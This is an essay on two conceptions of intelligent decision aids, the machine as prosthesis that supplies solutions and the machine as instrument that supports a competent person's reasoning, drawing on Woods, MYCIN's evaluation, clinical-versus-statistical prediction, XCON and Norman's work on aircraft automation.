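# Machine as Prosthesis or Machine as Instrument: Two Conceptions of Intelligent Decision Aids

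## What the two conceptions are

An intelligent decision aid is a computer system meant to help a person diagnose a fault, choose between options or plan a course of action. Researchers in the 1980s distinguished two conceptions of this help. A machine conceived as a prosthesis replaces human problem solving that its designers presume to be deficient, and it outputs a solution. A machine conceived as an instrument extends the perception and reasoning of a competent person, who stays in charge of the problem. The distinction belongs to cognitive systems engineering, the study and design of people and machines working as one system that perceives, decides and acts.

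In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) traced the interest in such aids to two developments. Automatic control had already shifted operators' work from manual skill towards monitoring, planning and handling faults. New programming techniques then made it possible to automate part of that mental work too. His article is the fullest early account of what happens to the person when a machine starts to supply the answers.

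### One storm, two aids

An airliner is five minutes out of Portland on its way to Northbrook, near Chicago. A line of thunderstorms lies across its route, with tops at 37,000 feet, and the aircraft can climb no higher than 33,000. The line has a gap, but it is forecast to close. The crew must fly around the storms, to the north or south.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave this case to 30 professional airline pilots, each using one of three versions of a computer planning tool. The task is harder than it looks on the map. Smith, McCoy and colleagues explain in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a report on the same experiment, that an aircraft can fly higher as it burns fuel and grows lighter, that some altitudes are normally open only to eastbound traffic, and that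 the planner has to trade safety against fuel, time and passenger comfort. The weather also does not always follow the forecast.

One version of the tool comes close to a prosthesis. When the program detected a problem with the original route, it displayed another one unprompted. It looked for the shortest route to the planned destination that avoided turbulence and rain, and drew it in orange beside the original in green. According to the instructions, the pilot could accept either route or make his own plan. One pilot compared the time and fuel for the two routes, checked the radar and turbulence displays, and took the orange route, which passed north of the storm.

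Another version, in which the program suggested no route, comes close to an instrument. The pilot built a route by clicking on navigational fixes, the named points that airliners fly between, and the program calculated the altitudes, the arrival time and the remaining fuel. One pilot sketched a route around the north of the storm, then one around the south. While drawing the southern route, he reasoned that the storm might drift further south than forecast, so he moved the route to allow for that. This route was much longer than the northern one, so he went north.

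All 30 pilots went north, and Layton and colleagues judged the routes reasonable. The case therefore cannot show which aid is better, but it does show how the work differs. The pilot with the orange line had a proposal to check, while the pilot with the sketching tool had to think of the alternatives himself, and drawing them leg by leg led him to ask how far he trusted the forecast.

Both versions mix the two conceptions. The automatic one kept the sketching tool, so a pilot who disliked the orange line could draw another, and the sketching one used an optimisation program to recommend altitudes. The third version fell between them: the pilot set the turbulence and rain he would tolerate, and the program found the shortest route within those limits, so the machine solved a problem that the pilot had framed. "Prosthesis" and "instrument" are best taken as names for a designer's idea of who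 does what, and a single product can combine both.

### The expert system and its user

The aids Woods had in mind were mostly expert systems. In the early 1980s, these were programs that held a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field, such as the choice of antibiotics, usually as a large collection of if-then rules. A rule for the storm might be "if the gap between two storm cells is closing, then discard any route through it." Another part of the program, the inference engine, chained these rules together until it reached a conclusion. Many rules included a number for the strength of the evidence, and the program combined these numbers into a score for each possible answer.

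To build one, a programmer called a knowledge engineer interviewed specialists, wrote their knowledge as rules, and ran the program on test cases. The specialists looked for bad answers, and the engineer repaired the rules. Woods observes that this method depended heavily on people who could spot and correct wrong answers. During development those people were experts working at leisure, but after delivery the user had to spot the errors.

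Woods describes a typical session with a hypothetical "computer consultant" of this sort. He leaves readers to judge how representative it is, though he adds that developers had built systems on this pattern and that commercial pressure favoured more of them. The session has five steps:

1. The user starts the session.
2. The machine controls the gathering of data.
3. The machine offers a solution.
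4. The user may ask for an explanation, if the program can give one.
5. The user accepts the solution and acts on it, or overrides it.

In the second step, the program determines which facts count. If the pilot over Oregon had been using such a consultant, he would have typed in position, altitude, fuel and weather when prompted. The program would have used his suspicion that the storm would drift south only if a rule called for it.

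The solution in the third step is often not a single, definite answer. Because these programs were imperfect, they typically listed several possible diagnoses with a likelihood for each, and the user had to work out what the recommendation was. The most likely diagnosis is one candidate, but a less likely one with graver consequences may deserve more attention. The likelihoods could also mislead users. Woods points out that the methods behind them usually justified only a ranking, while the display presented them as quantities on an even scale. If two diagnoses scored 0.8 and 0.4, a user could easily think the first was twice as likely, when the scores meant only that it ranked higher.

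The explanation in the fourth step usually justified the answer already given, often by listing the rules that had led to it. Some commercial developers were reluctant to provide even that. Woods had heard them worry that a competitor could reconstruct the product from enough of these lists, and that a customer's employee who learned diagnosis from good explanations might leave and start a competing business.

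### Data gatherer and solution filter

The five steps leave the person to act as a data gatherer, who supplies the facts the machine requests, and as a solution filter, who accepts its good solutions and rejects the bad ones. Woods drew this arrangement with the machine expert at the top, the environment at the bottom and the human in between, carrying data up and solutions down.

This arrangement could arise without anyone intending it. In Woods's account, the designers set out to build a machine that solves problems, then found that it still needed a way to learn about the world and act on it. Automating those links was extra work, so they left them to the user. The interface designer then had to work out, in Woods's words, "how to use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment".

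Developers tried to make data entry easier and to persuade the user to adopt the answer. They treated persuasion as a separate problem from the quality of the solutions. Langlotz and Shortliffe, who worked on medical systems, wrote in 1983 that "excellent decision making performance does not guarantee user acceptance". One remedy they proposed was to add other useful functions, such as standard report generation, to the same computer. Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber went further in a Stanford report of the same year, *Knowledge Engineering*, suggesting that a system should let physicians report the facts they considered important even if the program made no use of them. Physicians using such a system would feel that they were contributing to the diagnosis but would have no influence on it. Woods, who italicised their suggestion, thought poor acceptance was more often a symptom of bad design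 than a fault in the user.

### The joint cognitive system and two tests of success

Woods instead took the joint cognitive system as the unit of design. He defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and modify what it does. People are cognitive systems, and so are some programs. A person and a machine together form another type, the joint cognitive system, an idea Woods credits to *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, his 1983 paper with Hollnagel. On this view, anyone who gives a decision aid to a user has designed a joint system, whether or not they thought about the human half of it.

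The test of success depends on what counts as the system. For the builder of an expert system, the system is the machine, and it is effective if its solutions are usually correct. Woods cites *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, a 1979 paper by Yu and colleagues, as an example of this test. He explains in a note that "usually" means the machine working alone is right more often than the expected practitioners working alone. For the designer of a joint system, the system is the person and machine together, and they should perform better than either could alone.

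An invented example shows how the two tests differ. Suppose that a machine alone gets 90 cases in 100 right and a person alone gets 80. The machine passes the builder's test. If the person then acts as its solution filter and accepts everything, the pair scores 90, the same as the machine alone. Suppose also that the person, working alone, would have solved six of the ten cases that the machine gets wrong. A perfect filter would override the machine only in those six, and the pair would score 96. A poor filter might fix three of the six but also replace eight correct solutions with wrong ones, and the pair would score 85, which is worse than the machine alone. The builder's test cannot distinguish these outcomes because the machine's accuracy is the same in all of them.

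By the same arithmetic, there can be a gain only if the person is right in some cases where the machine is wrong, and recognises those cases. Woods therefore cared more about how their knowledge differs than about which of them knows more. He expected the person and the machine to have partial, overlapping expertise, and he borrowed a distinction from equipment reliability between redundant units, which do the same job in the same way, and diverse units, which do it differently. If the pilot and the program both rely on the same forecast, a second opinion adds little when that forecast is wrong.

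The joint test allows for automation. A machine so accurate that no person could improve on it would fail the test, but it might then be sensible to remove the filter. Woods accepts an automated decision system when the problem is a dangerous environment, and a redundant one when the problem is human inconsistency or memory lapses. He demands that designers find out what goes wrong in the existing work before they decide what to build.

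### Two kinds of consultant

Woods reduces the disagreement to the meaning of the word "consultant". In one sense, a consultant is someone called in to solve a problem presumed to be beyond another person's skill. A designer who accepts this meaning must build better automatic problem solvers and get people to call on them. This is the conception of the machine as prosthesis, which by definition presumes that the person using it is deficient.

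In the other sense, that of the instrument, a consultant provides information to a problem solver who remains in charge, much as a staff member does for a manager. An instrument can contain as much artificial intelligence as an expert system, but its output differs. Woods lists warnings that a plan lacks something it requires, reminders of information that may be relevant, and reports of likely consequences and side effects.

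He saw two ways to build such an aid. One is critiquing, in which the person proposes a solution and the machine comments on it. A critiquing program for the storm would wait for the pilot to draw a southern route, and might then report that it runs into a headwind and leaves little spare fuel. The other is to put the knowledge into the display, so that the person sees how the route relates to the weather without receiving advice. The sketching tool, which shows routes over the weather map, is closer to this second approach.

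### Where the words come from

Woods makes this argument in 1985 without using either "prosthesis" or "instrument" as a name for a kind of aid. It is uncertain where the two words first appeared as a pair, but the most likely places are works he wrote with colleagues over the following years. The earliest candidate is Roth, Bennett and Woods's *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine* (1987). Another is Woods and Roth's *Cognitive Engineering* (1988), an article on human problem solving with tools, although its abstract contains neither term. Woods and Roth also published a handbook chapter on cognitive systems engineering that year. A later candidate is *Behind Human Error* (1994), by Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, although its subject index has no entry for either word. The pairing is a convention of this one field, and other writers on computing have used "prosthesis" in nearly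 the opposite sense, for a device that extends a person's powers.

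## The case for machines that supply the solution

A patient with meningitis needs the right drug and has little reason to care who chose it. The core of the argument for the machine as prosthesis is that if a machine chooses better than the physician, the patient should get the machine's choice. On this view, giving the physician a larger part in the decision may improve the answer but also risks making it worse. In the invented example of the 100 cases, a poor filter reduced the machine's 90 correct answers to 85.

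Woods also warned that a person and a machine together may do worse than the machine alone, and he counted this against machines that supply solutions. Someone who trusts the machine could instead take it as a reason to remove the person.

Either way, the argument only works if the machine in fact decides better than people do. Medical researchers tested this on an expert system in the 1970s. By then, psychologists had been comparing people with formulas much simpler than that system for 25 years.

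### A blind test of MYCIN

MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford, recommended antimicrobial drugs, first for bacterial infections of the blood and later for meningitis. Treatment often has to begin before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to infer the likely organisms from the patient's age, history and test results. It then had to find drugs that would work against them without harming the patient, for instance by triggering an allergy.

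An early evaluation of MYCIN on blood infections went well, but it was not blinded, and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each patient. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human prescribers on meningitis cases, concealing which prescriptions were MYCIN's. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from hospital records, with at least one each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis. The researchers gave written summaries of the cases to MYCIN and to five Stanford faculty specialists, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. The human prescribers could consult any textbook and take as long as they liked. The treatments the patients had actually received made up a tenth set of prescriptions.

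Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all the prescriptions. They saw them in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. For each case they first made their own recommendation, then classed each prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most evaluators (of 10) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
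|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest rating of the ten prescribers, but its lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues report a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis that the evaluators rated all ten alike. Because the test covers all ten together, including the student, it does not establish that MYCIN was better than the best specialist.

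The program was also sparing with drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but they did so by prescribing several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

Some of the reasons for MYCIN's performance apply to machines in general. A program retains every rare disease entered into it and checks every risk factor each time. In one case, the clue to tuberculosis was a week of headaches and other neurological symptoms before admission, which a busy reader could overlook. In another, the best drug combination had appeared only in recent issues of specialist journals, but MYCIN's rules already included it.

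The result is weaker evidence than the ranking suggests, because the ratings measure agreement among experts who often disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice as unacceptable. So 65% is not the share of patients the program would have cured. On the more objective measure, whether the drugs covered the organism later found to be responsible, MYCIN tied with three of the specialists and with the treatment actually given.

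MYCIN also started from a summary. Physicians had already examined the patients, ordered the tests and noted what they found, so the comparison covered only the last stage of the work. Yu and colleagues compared the program with doctors working without it, and they left open whether practising physicians would accept it and how it would affect patient care. The study is good evidence that a machine could match specialists at a narrow and difficult choice, but it did not test how the same specialists would have done with the machine's answer in front of them.

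### Formulas against clinicians

Ten cases are weak support for a general claim. Much more evidence comes from psychology, where the "machine" was often just an equation.

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will relapse. A clinician can read each file, perhaps talk to colleagues, and reach a judgement. Psychologists call this clinical prediction. Alternatively, a clerk can take a few facts from the file, such as a test score and the number of earlier admissions, multiply each by a fixed weight, add the results and compare the total with a cut-off. This is called statistical or mechanical prediction. The clerk doesn't need to understand the patient, and the same file always produces the same answer.

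The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the available comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction in 1954 and concluded that they strongly favoured the statistical method. The retrospective *Clinical versus statistical prediction* judges that his conclusion has stood up extremely well. Grove and Meehl reported on 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996) and found the mechanical method "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a tally in which no more than 5 percent of these studies favoured the clinician.

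The advantage of mechanical prediction is consistent but modest. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found it about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In more than half of the studies, then, the formula had no large lead, and since clinicians won so few, most of these must have been close to ties. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate. Even when the two methods are equally accurate, the formula can be the better choice because a clerk's time costs less than a clinician's.

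The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts facing high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and follow a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate. They add that discovering such a formula takes some expertise.

This literature also gives a reason for the division of labour that Woods criticised. The weak point in human judgement appears to be combining many pieces of information into one decision. People are good at collecting the information, and a formula's inputs may well include an interviewer's rating of the patient. If that is right, the role of data gatherer suits people well, with the machine combining what they observe.

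The first of two good replies is that formulas suit only certain kinds of problem. A formula needs a fixed question, a known set of relevant facts and, usually, a stock of past cases with known outcomes. Predicting whether a patient will relapse can meet those conditions. The pilot over Oregon, however, first had to decide which routes to consider. The studies that Grove and colleagues analysed concerned human health and behaviour, and their results apply to fault diagnosis or flight planning only as far as those tasks resemble prediction from a case file.

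The other reply is that the main comparison is between a person's judgement and a formula's. It gives a strong reason to use the formula, but on its own it does not settle whether the clinician should see the formula's answer, be free to dispute it or be unable to change it. Defenders of the prosthesis need the further premise that people who may overrule a good formula will usually do so in the wrong cases. Whether that is true depends on how well people can recognise a wrong answer.

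### Why nobody used MYCIN

MYCIN never entered routine use in hospitals, despite its accuracy. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they could have tested it in a clinic with little extra effort, but expected physicians to reject it for "mundane reasons quite separate from its excellent decision-making performance". Langlotz and Shortliffe made the same distinction between accuracy and acceptance.

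Physicians had mundane reasons for not using the system. Most seemed satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics. Anyone who did want advice had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the shared research computer was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. These reasons are unrelated to whether the system recommended the right drugs, so on these points the separation between accuracy and acceptance holds.

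The developers also regretted that MYCIN controlled the session, and this regret fits Woods's diagnosis of bad design better, because machine control was his example of it. The reason for that control was largely technical. Letting physicians open by describing the patient would have required a program that understood free English, which the developers wanted to avoid. So they had the program work backwards from its possible conclusions and ask for each fact as it needed it, with questions that could usually be answered in a word or two. As a result, a physician who knew the crucial fact had to wait for the program to ask about it. A visiting researcher, Alain Bonnet, built an addition that let physicians volunteer information at the start, but it never worked well enough to go into MYCIN.

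The group's next system, ONCOCIN, helped physicians manage chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. It was in limited use at a Stanford clinic from May 1981. The designers began by studying how information moved through the clinic. The physician filled in an on-screen copy of the usual paper form, in any order, and could leave most fields blank. Meanwhile the program worked out a treatment plan, which the physician could accept or modify. The session took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in the form by hand.

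ONCOCIN weakens one of Woods's objections while remaining a prosthesis. It gave the physician much more control over the conversation but still supplied the plan. A machine can therefore supply the solution without controlling the session, so an objection to one is not automatically an objection to the other.

MYCIN's later history also qualifies its high score. Its developers stopped working on it in late 1978, and within five years its knowledge was badly out of date because a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of many common infections. A machine that decides better than specialists one year may not do so a few years later, and someone has to notice when that happens.

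### A machine that did supply the solution

The best reply to doubts about acceptance is R1, an expert system later called XCON. Digital Equipment Corporation sold VAX computers to order, each assembled from about 90 components. Before assembly, someone had to check that an order was consistent and complete, add whatever was missing and draw diagrams of how everything fitted together. R1 took over most of this work, and by 1986 it configured over 97 percent of the orders for VAX-11 machines (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). Bobrow and colleagues also report that its configurations were more accurate than before and took much less time.

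The employees who had done the job by hand produced more and were more satisfied, according to Bobrow and colleagues, because the program took over the repetitive orders and left them the interesting ones, rather than reducing them to data gatherers. The configurations were also more uniform in style, so the company could tune its factory to them.

This success took a great deal of upkeep. The first prototype, tested in 1980, had about 750 rules and kept making mistakes, and the company nearly cancelled the project three times. A group then monitored reported problems and sorted them by cause, such as a wrong component description or a missing piece of configuration knowledge. Each type of genuine fault had a named person who had to correct it. By 1986 the system had about 3,500 rules and had taken more than 50 person-years of work.

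The task also suited a solution-giving machine unusually well. A computer with a missing part does not work, and the customer does not pay until it does, so the company discovered mistakes quickly and had a strong motive to trace them. By contrast, a physician who prescribes the wrong drug may never learn that another would have worked better.

The same article describes a second program, Pride, built on the opposite plan. It helped Xerox engineers design the mechanism that moves paper through a copier. Pride could generate designs and check an engineer's own, but its designers called it an assistant because they expected it would always lack some of the relevant knowledge. When its suggestions failed to repair a faulty design, it prompted the engineer for guidance. The contrast suggests that the case for letting the machine supply the answer is stronger when designers can write down more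 completely what a task requires and when errors become apparent sooner.

### Users who want an answer

Some situations favour a supplied solution because of who the user is or where the work happens. The clearest case is a user who lacks the skill, because an instrument that extends a person's reasoning has less to offer someone with little relevant reasoning to extend. Yu and colleagues hoped that MYCIN would help physicians with little experience of particular infections. By their scores, adopting all of MYCIN's prescriptions would have raised the best specialist's total from 50 acceptable ratings to 52, and the student's from 24 to 52.

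Woods thought the assumption of an incompetent user "almost always unwarranted". That warning is fair for experienced operators but weaker for a medical student facing a case of tuberculous meningitis. The more serious difficulty is that unskilled users gain the most from the machine's good answers but are probably the least able to catch its mistakes.

Danger is a different reason to let a machine decide, and Woods too accepted automation in dangerous settings. Using a machine there may be justified even if its decisions are slightly worse than a person's, because it keeps someone out of a fire or a radiation leak. But this argument supports removing the person altogether, not keeping them in danger to approve the machine's solutions.

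Another argument draws on the ordinary practice of referral. When a family doctor sends a patient to a surgeon, the surgeon is expected to take over the problem. People routinely want this kind of help, and they are often right to. Woods agreed, but pointed out that a referral generally transfers both authority and responsibility. With a decision aid, the machine in effect takes over the problem while the user still answers for the result. He called this the responsibility-authority double bind, in which the user is to blame for a bad outcome but may have little practical power to overrule the machine. The comparison with referral would hold only if some other party, such as the hospital or the manufacturer, took on the responsibility. Yu and colleagues listed the legal implications of MYCIN among the questions still to answer.

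The case for machines that supply the solution seems strongest under extreme time pressure. A person with ten seconds to act cannot use help with framing the problem, but a ready answer can save him. Yet he also has no time to check that answer, so he cannot reliably screen out the machine's mistakes. The machine should therefore act by itself if it is reliable enough, and if it isn't, the person needs to know that before an emergency.

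### Norman on half-intelligent machines

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, addressed this last difficulty in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), a paper on automatic control, mostly in aircraft. He argued that the trouble comes from machines of intermediate intelligence, which are powerful enough to take over work from people but not to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a colleague would. His remedy was to make the automation either less intelligent or more intelligent.

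In one of his cases, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine in 1985. The autopilot corrected for the resulting pull to the right until it could correct no further, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it.

On another flight, fuel was leaking from one wing, and the autopilot was compensating for the imbalance by turning the control wheel. The wheel was in plain view of three people, but none of them noticed until one remarked on an odd fuel reading. Norman took part in an informal repeat of this incident in a NASA simulator. The second officer there also missed the position of the wheel, although he had read the accident report.

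Norman then asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flight would be automated either way, but a first officer would probably have said that he kept having to correct more and more, and wondered aloud why. Norman concludes that the autopilot's silence was at fault. He supports this with a 1979 crash that involved no automation. A commuter airline captain became incapacitated during the approach to Cape Cod, and his first officer did not realise because this captain rarely answered him even under normal conditions.

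Whether better machines would solve the problem Norman describes depends on what improves. An autopilot strong enough to offset a greater loss of thrust would have held the 747 level for longer, and the crew would have learned of the failing engine later. An autopilot of the original strength that reported its growing effort would have given them time to act. Norman's "more intelligent" machine needs this ability to report, which he describes as monitoring its own monitoring. He thought it was easy to program for any one known fault, but that no one yet knew how to build it as a general ability.

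Better performance at the main task removes the problem only if the equipment never fails and can handle every situation. Norman writes that such equipment would need no operator, and so there would be no one to inform. With anything less, he expects unexpected events. A more accurate machine fails less often, but the person who has to deal with each failure has had less warning and perhaps less practice. Norman prefers a machine that reports continually on what it is doing. This moves away from the pure prosthesis because the machine still does the work but keeps a competent person able to take over.

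Defenders of the solution-giving machine can accept nearly all of this and still prefer it. Norman himself reports that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread, and that people usually credited the automation. A machine that prevents many failures may be worth using even if it makes a few others harder to handle, depending on how many of each occur in a given kind of work.

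## The case for machines that support the person's own reasoning

Norman wanted an autopilot to report its growing effort, but it would still be flying the aircraft. Woods wanted a bigger change, with computers helping people reach decisions instead of making or recommending the decisions for them.

He had three complaints about machines that supply solutions. They take control of the session, they leave users responsible for results they can do little to change, and the obvious way to check their answers is to solve the problem again. He concluded that designers should find out where people's reasoning now goes wrong and build aids to help there. The complaints differ in strength, and not all apply to every machine that offers a solution.

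### Who controls the session

In the five-step session, the program determines which facts matter and when the user may supply them. Woods wrote that human factors research had already shown that machine control can badly affect users and the performance of the whole system. The works he cites deal with a steel rolling mill, job stress among people at video displays, and structured jobs done through computers. Applying their findings to expert systems is reasonable, but it requires an inference.

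He also quotes a more direct example from Finegold, who wrote in 1984 about programs that lay out wiring on integrated circuits. An experienced designer could either leave the whole layout to the program or do it all himself. If the program placed all but five wires, the designer had to place those without knowing the reasons for its other placements. He therefore had to rethink the layout from the beginning, and the program saved him very little work.

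Program control was popular because it was simple to build. Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, grant that it gave MYCIN a clear and simple design, but add that empirical studies have shown such programs to be unacceptable in use. They also reject the assumption behind many knowledge-based systems that users can state their whole problem in advance. In large software projects, for example, the requirements kept changing because customers and developers were both still learning what the work involved.

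Sharing control makes a system harder to build, however. When their group built a help system that let users volunteer information, it needed more elaborate underlying knowledge as well as a different interface. Bonnet's failed addition to MYCIN also suggests that sharing control is difficult. The complaint about control is fair to make about the consultation programs of the early 1980s, but it does not apply to a machine such as ONCOCIN, which supplied the plan without controlling the conversation.

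### Responsibility without authority

The responsibility-authority double bind is harder to remove through design. A physician who is responsible for the patient can in principle overrule the machine, but Woods doubted that the physician could do so in practice, because the only options are to accept or reject its output. He expected users either to reject the machine every time, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call it unreliable, or never to override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them.

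The wish to avoid blame can lead a physician either to defer to a machine or to reject its advice. Suppose he expects nine times as much blame for wrongly overriding the machine as for wrongly following it. To minimize his expected blame, he should override it only when he is more than 90 percent sure that it is wrong. If both mistakes brought equal blame, the threshold would be 50 percent. If his hospital instead blamed him far more for wrongly following the machine, he should reject almost all of its advice.

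Woods cites reports of the double bind among users of decision aids without artificial intelligence, and at the steel mill, where the design of the new automation had neglected the operator's new role as its supervisor. More recent evidence suggests that users have more than two choices. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI information in treatment decisions, found that some of them adapted the machine's plan to their own style of practice, often when it was more aggressive than they would normally choose, for example when it added a second drug to raise a patient's blood pressure. So the interface is partly responsible for limiting users to accepting or rejecting a plan, and letting them edit it gives them more options. But editing doesn't remove the fear of blame, and a physician who is afraid to overrule a plan may also be afraid to change much of it.

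The calculation also suggests that a hospital could ease the double bind without using an instrument, by promising not to punish reasonable overrides. Instruments can create the same problem. If a program warns a physician about his plan, he ignores the warning and the patient dies, the warning may count against him. The double bind is a strong objection to giving someone a machine's answer and all of the blame, but part of the remedy is to assign the blame differently.

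### A second answer or a different kind of help

A person can check a machine's solution by working out their own and comparing the two. In Woods's terms, this makes the person and the machine redundant rather than diverse.

The invented example of the 100 cases shows why redundancy can fail to improve accuracy. The machine alone got 90 right, and the person alone got 80, including six that the machine got wrong. Both got the other 74 right, so in 16 cases the machine was right and the person was wrong. If the person solves every case and then compares answers, the two will differ in at least 22 cases, and the machine will be right in 16 of those. Someone who knows only that the answers differ should therefore choose the machine's answer every time. The pair then gets 90 right, the same as the machine alone.

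Redundancy helps only if a disagreement with the machine leads the person to recheck and find the mistake. That is plausible for memory lapses, where Woods himself accepted redundancy, because a physician who sees the drug he forgot can often recognise the omission at once. It is less plausible when both answers rest on long chains of judgement.

Now suppose that the machine offers no answer, and that 15 of the person's 20 mistakes come from overlooking a relevant fact. If a display that draws attention to such facts prevents 12 of those mistakes, the person scores 92 and does better than the machine alone. If it prevents only eight, the person scores 88, and using the machine alone would have been better. This kind of aid is worth having when its designer has found the main cause of the person's mistakes and it prevents most of them.

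Woods drew further support from mathematical models in which an automatic monitor raises an alert and a person decides whether to believe it. He concluded from them that the monitor's output is more useful as evidence for the person to weigh than as a solution to accept or reject. But this evidence quickly loses value if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting events, even when it is a sensitive detector. For example, an alarm that sounds at the faintest chance of turbulence won't miss any, but the crew learns almost nothing from hearing it.

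### Starting from the weak point

This is why Woods wanted designers to begin with what currently goes wrong. When people diagnose less well than one would like, he thought designers should ask which part of diagnosis is the bottleneck. If they simply build a machine that diagnoses, they risk solving the wrong problem.

*Critiquing* (Gertner, 1994) describes expert judges' reviews of the care that 97 trauma surgery patients received. The most common errors included risky diagnostic procedures done without good reason, missing treatments, and urgent actions taken too late. Each calls for a different kind of help, since a reminder may prompt a physician to give a forgotten treatment but will not discourage an unnecessary test.

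Woods named three weak points that studies of people at work had found, and asked whether a machine's solution would counteract any of them.

**Fixation** occurs when people hold to one assessment of a situation and stop considering others too early. A machine's solution might reduce or worsen it, depending on what the solution is and when it arrives. If the pilot over Oregon has already settled on going north, an orange line to the north gives him another reason to stop thinking about the south. If he is intent on the closing gap, the same line could make him reconsider. If a solution arrives before he has thought about the storm at all, he may fixate on it. The ranked lists of diagnoses that Woods found confusing have one advantage here, because they include some alternatives.

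People are poor at counterfactual reasoning, which includes working out whether one event would have happened without another. A program that recalculates the fuel for any altitude lets a crew check whether fuel would have run low had they flown at a different one. They can't learn this from a recommended route, and may not be able to learn it from a list of the rules behind the recommendation.

It also matters whether the person or the machine works out the consequences of each alternative. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts intended to make people think harder about AI-generated plans for writing tasks. Prompts to examine a plan's assumptions did most to reduce overreliance (accepting machine output that the person should have rejected), and they added no mental load. What-if prompts made people trace an alternative's consequences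 through the whole plan, which is demanding. A good instrument would do that tracing and let the person choose which alternatives to try.

When a machine compares the alternatives and one looks better, users may read the comparison as a recommendation, even if the designer did not intend one. One clinician in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* looked at the predicted risks of giving a patient diuretics and of doing nothing, and thought the AI was suggesting diuretics. When the predictions barely differed, some clinicians concluded that neither option was clearly better.

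When a person has trouble finding the important facts, a machine connected directly to the instruments can bypass the problem by collecting the data itself. A consultant program that relies on the user's typing still needs that person to find the facts. The program's questions will help if they happen to cover what matters in the case. Woods preferred an aid that directs the person's attention to the data relevant to the situation.

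These cases support Woods's demand for a diagnosis before any solution, because the same solution can help with one weakness and aggravate another. They don't justify a general rule against offering solutions, since a solution can break a fixation or spare someone a search for data.

### What good human advisers do

Woods also looked at how people advise each other, drawing on Alty and Coombs's paired articles on advisory services for university computer users, *Face-to-face guidance of university computer users* (1980). According to Woods, they found that the adviser firmly controlled the unsatisfactory encounters. He asked the user for specific facts, thought the matter over and gave a solution, with little explanation of how he had reached it. He did little to help the user define the problem. His advice usually solved a problem, but often not quite the one the user had. A user might,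 for instance, learn how to print a table in smaller type when his real difficulty was that it had too many columns.

Woods thought these encounters were strikingly similar to sessions with his hypothetical computer consultant. In the more successful encounters, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted a specialist in the local system. The two shared control, and each stepped outside his own field as they worked out which facts were important and used them to define the problem better.

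These findings fit his argument well, but cause and effect are unclear. The successful encounters may have gone well because the users were experienced, and an adviser may take control because the user cannot say what they need.

A later study makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Fischer and Reeves recorded conversations between customers and sales staff at a hardware shop in Boulder, Colorado, which stocked more than 350,000 different items. Many customers knew little about the products. One asked for heaters for a downstairs hallway. The salesperson asked about the ceiling height, and they agreed on two heaters. Then the customer mentioned that the hallway was cold because a staircase at one end led up to a landing with a high ceiling. This changed the problem from adding heat to keeping it in, and the salesperson suggested a door across the stairs or a ceiling fan to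 blow the warm air back down.

An adviser who stopped at the first workable solution would have sold two heaters. Fischer and Reeves observe that customers generally understood the problem better at first, while the staff knew more about possible solutions, and that both learned as they talked. This suggests that someone can share control usefully without being an expert in the adviser's field. However, the researchers chose the shop for its reputation and growth, so the recordings show how good advice can proceed but cannot prove that shared control made it good.

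Woods used the research on advisers to list the questions that a good adviser must be able to answer. The right-hand column applies them to the storm.

| What the adviser must be able to explain | A question the crew might ask |
|---|---|
| What would happen if the person took a given action | If we head for the gap, what happens if it closes early? |
| The side effects of an action | Does the southern detour use up the fuel we need for a delay at Chicago? |
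| How two things interact | Can we fly both the longer route and the lower altitude on this fuel? |
| What produces an effect | Why would the northern route be rough at this altitude? |
| How to prevent it | Would a different altitude avoid the turbulence? |
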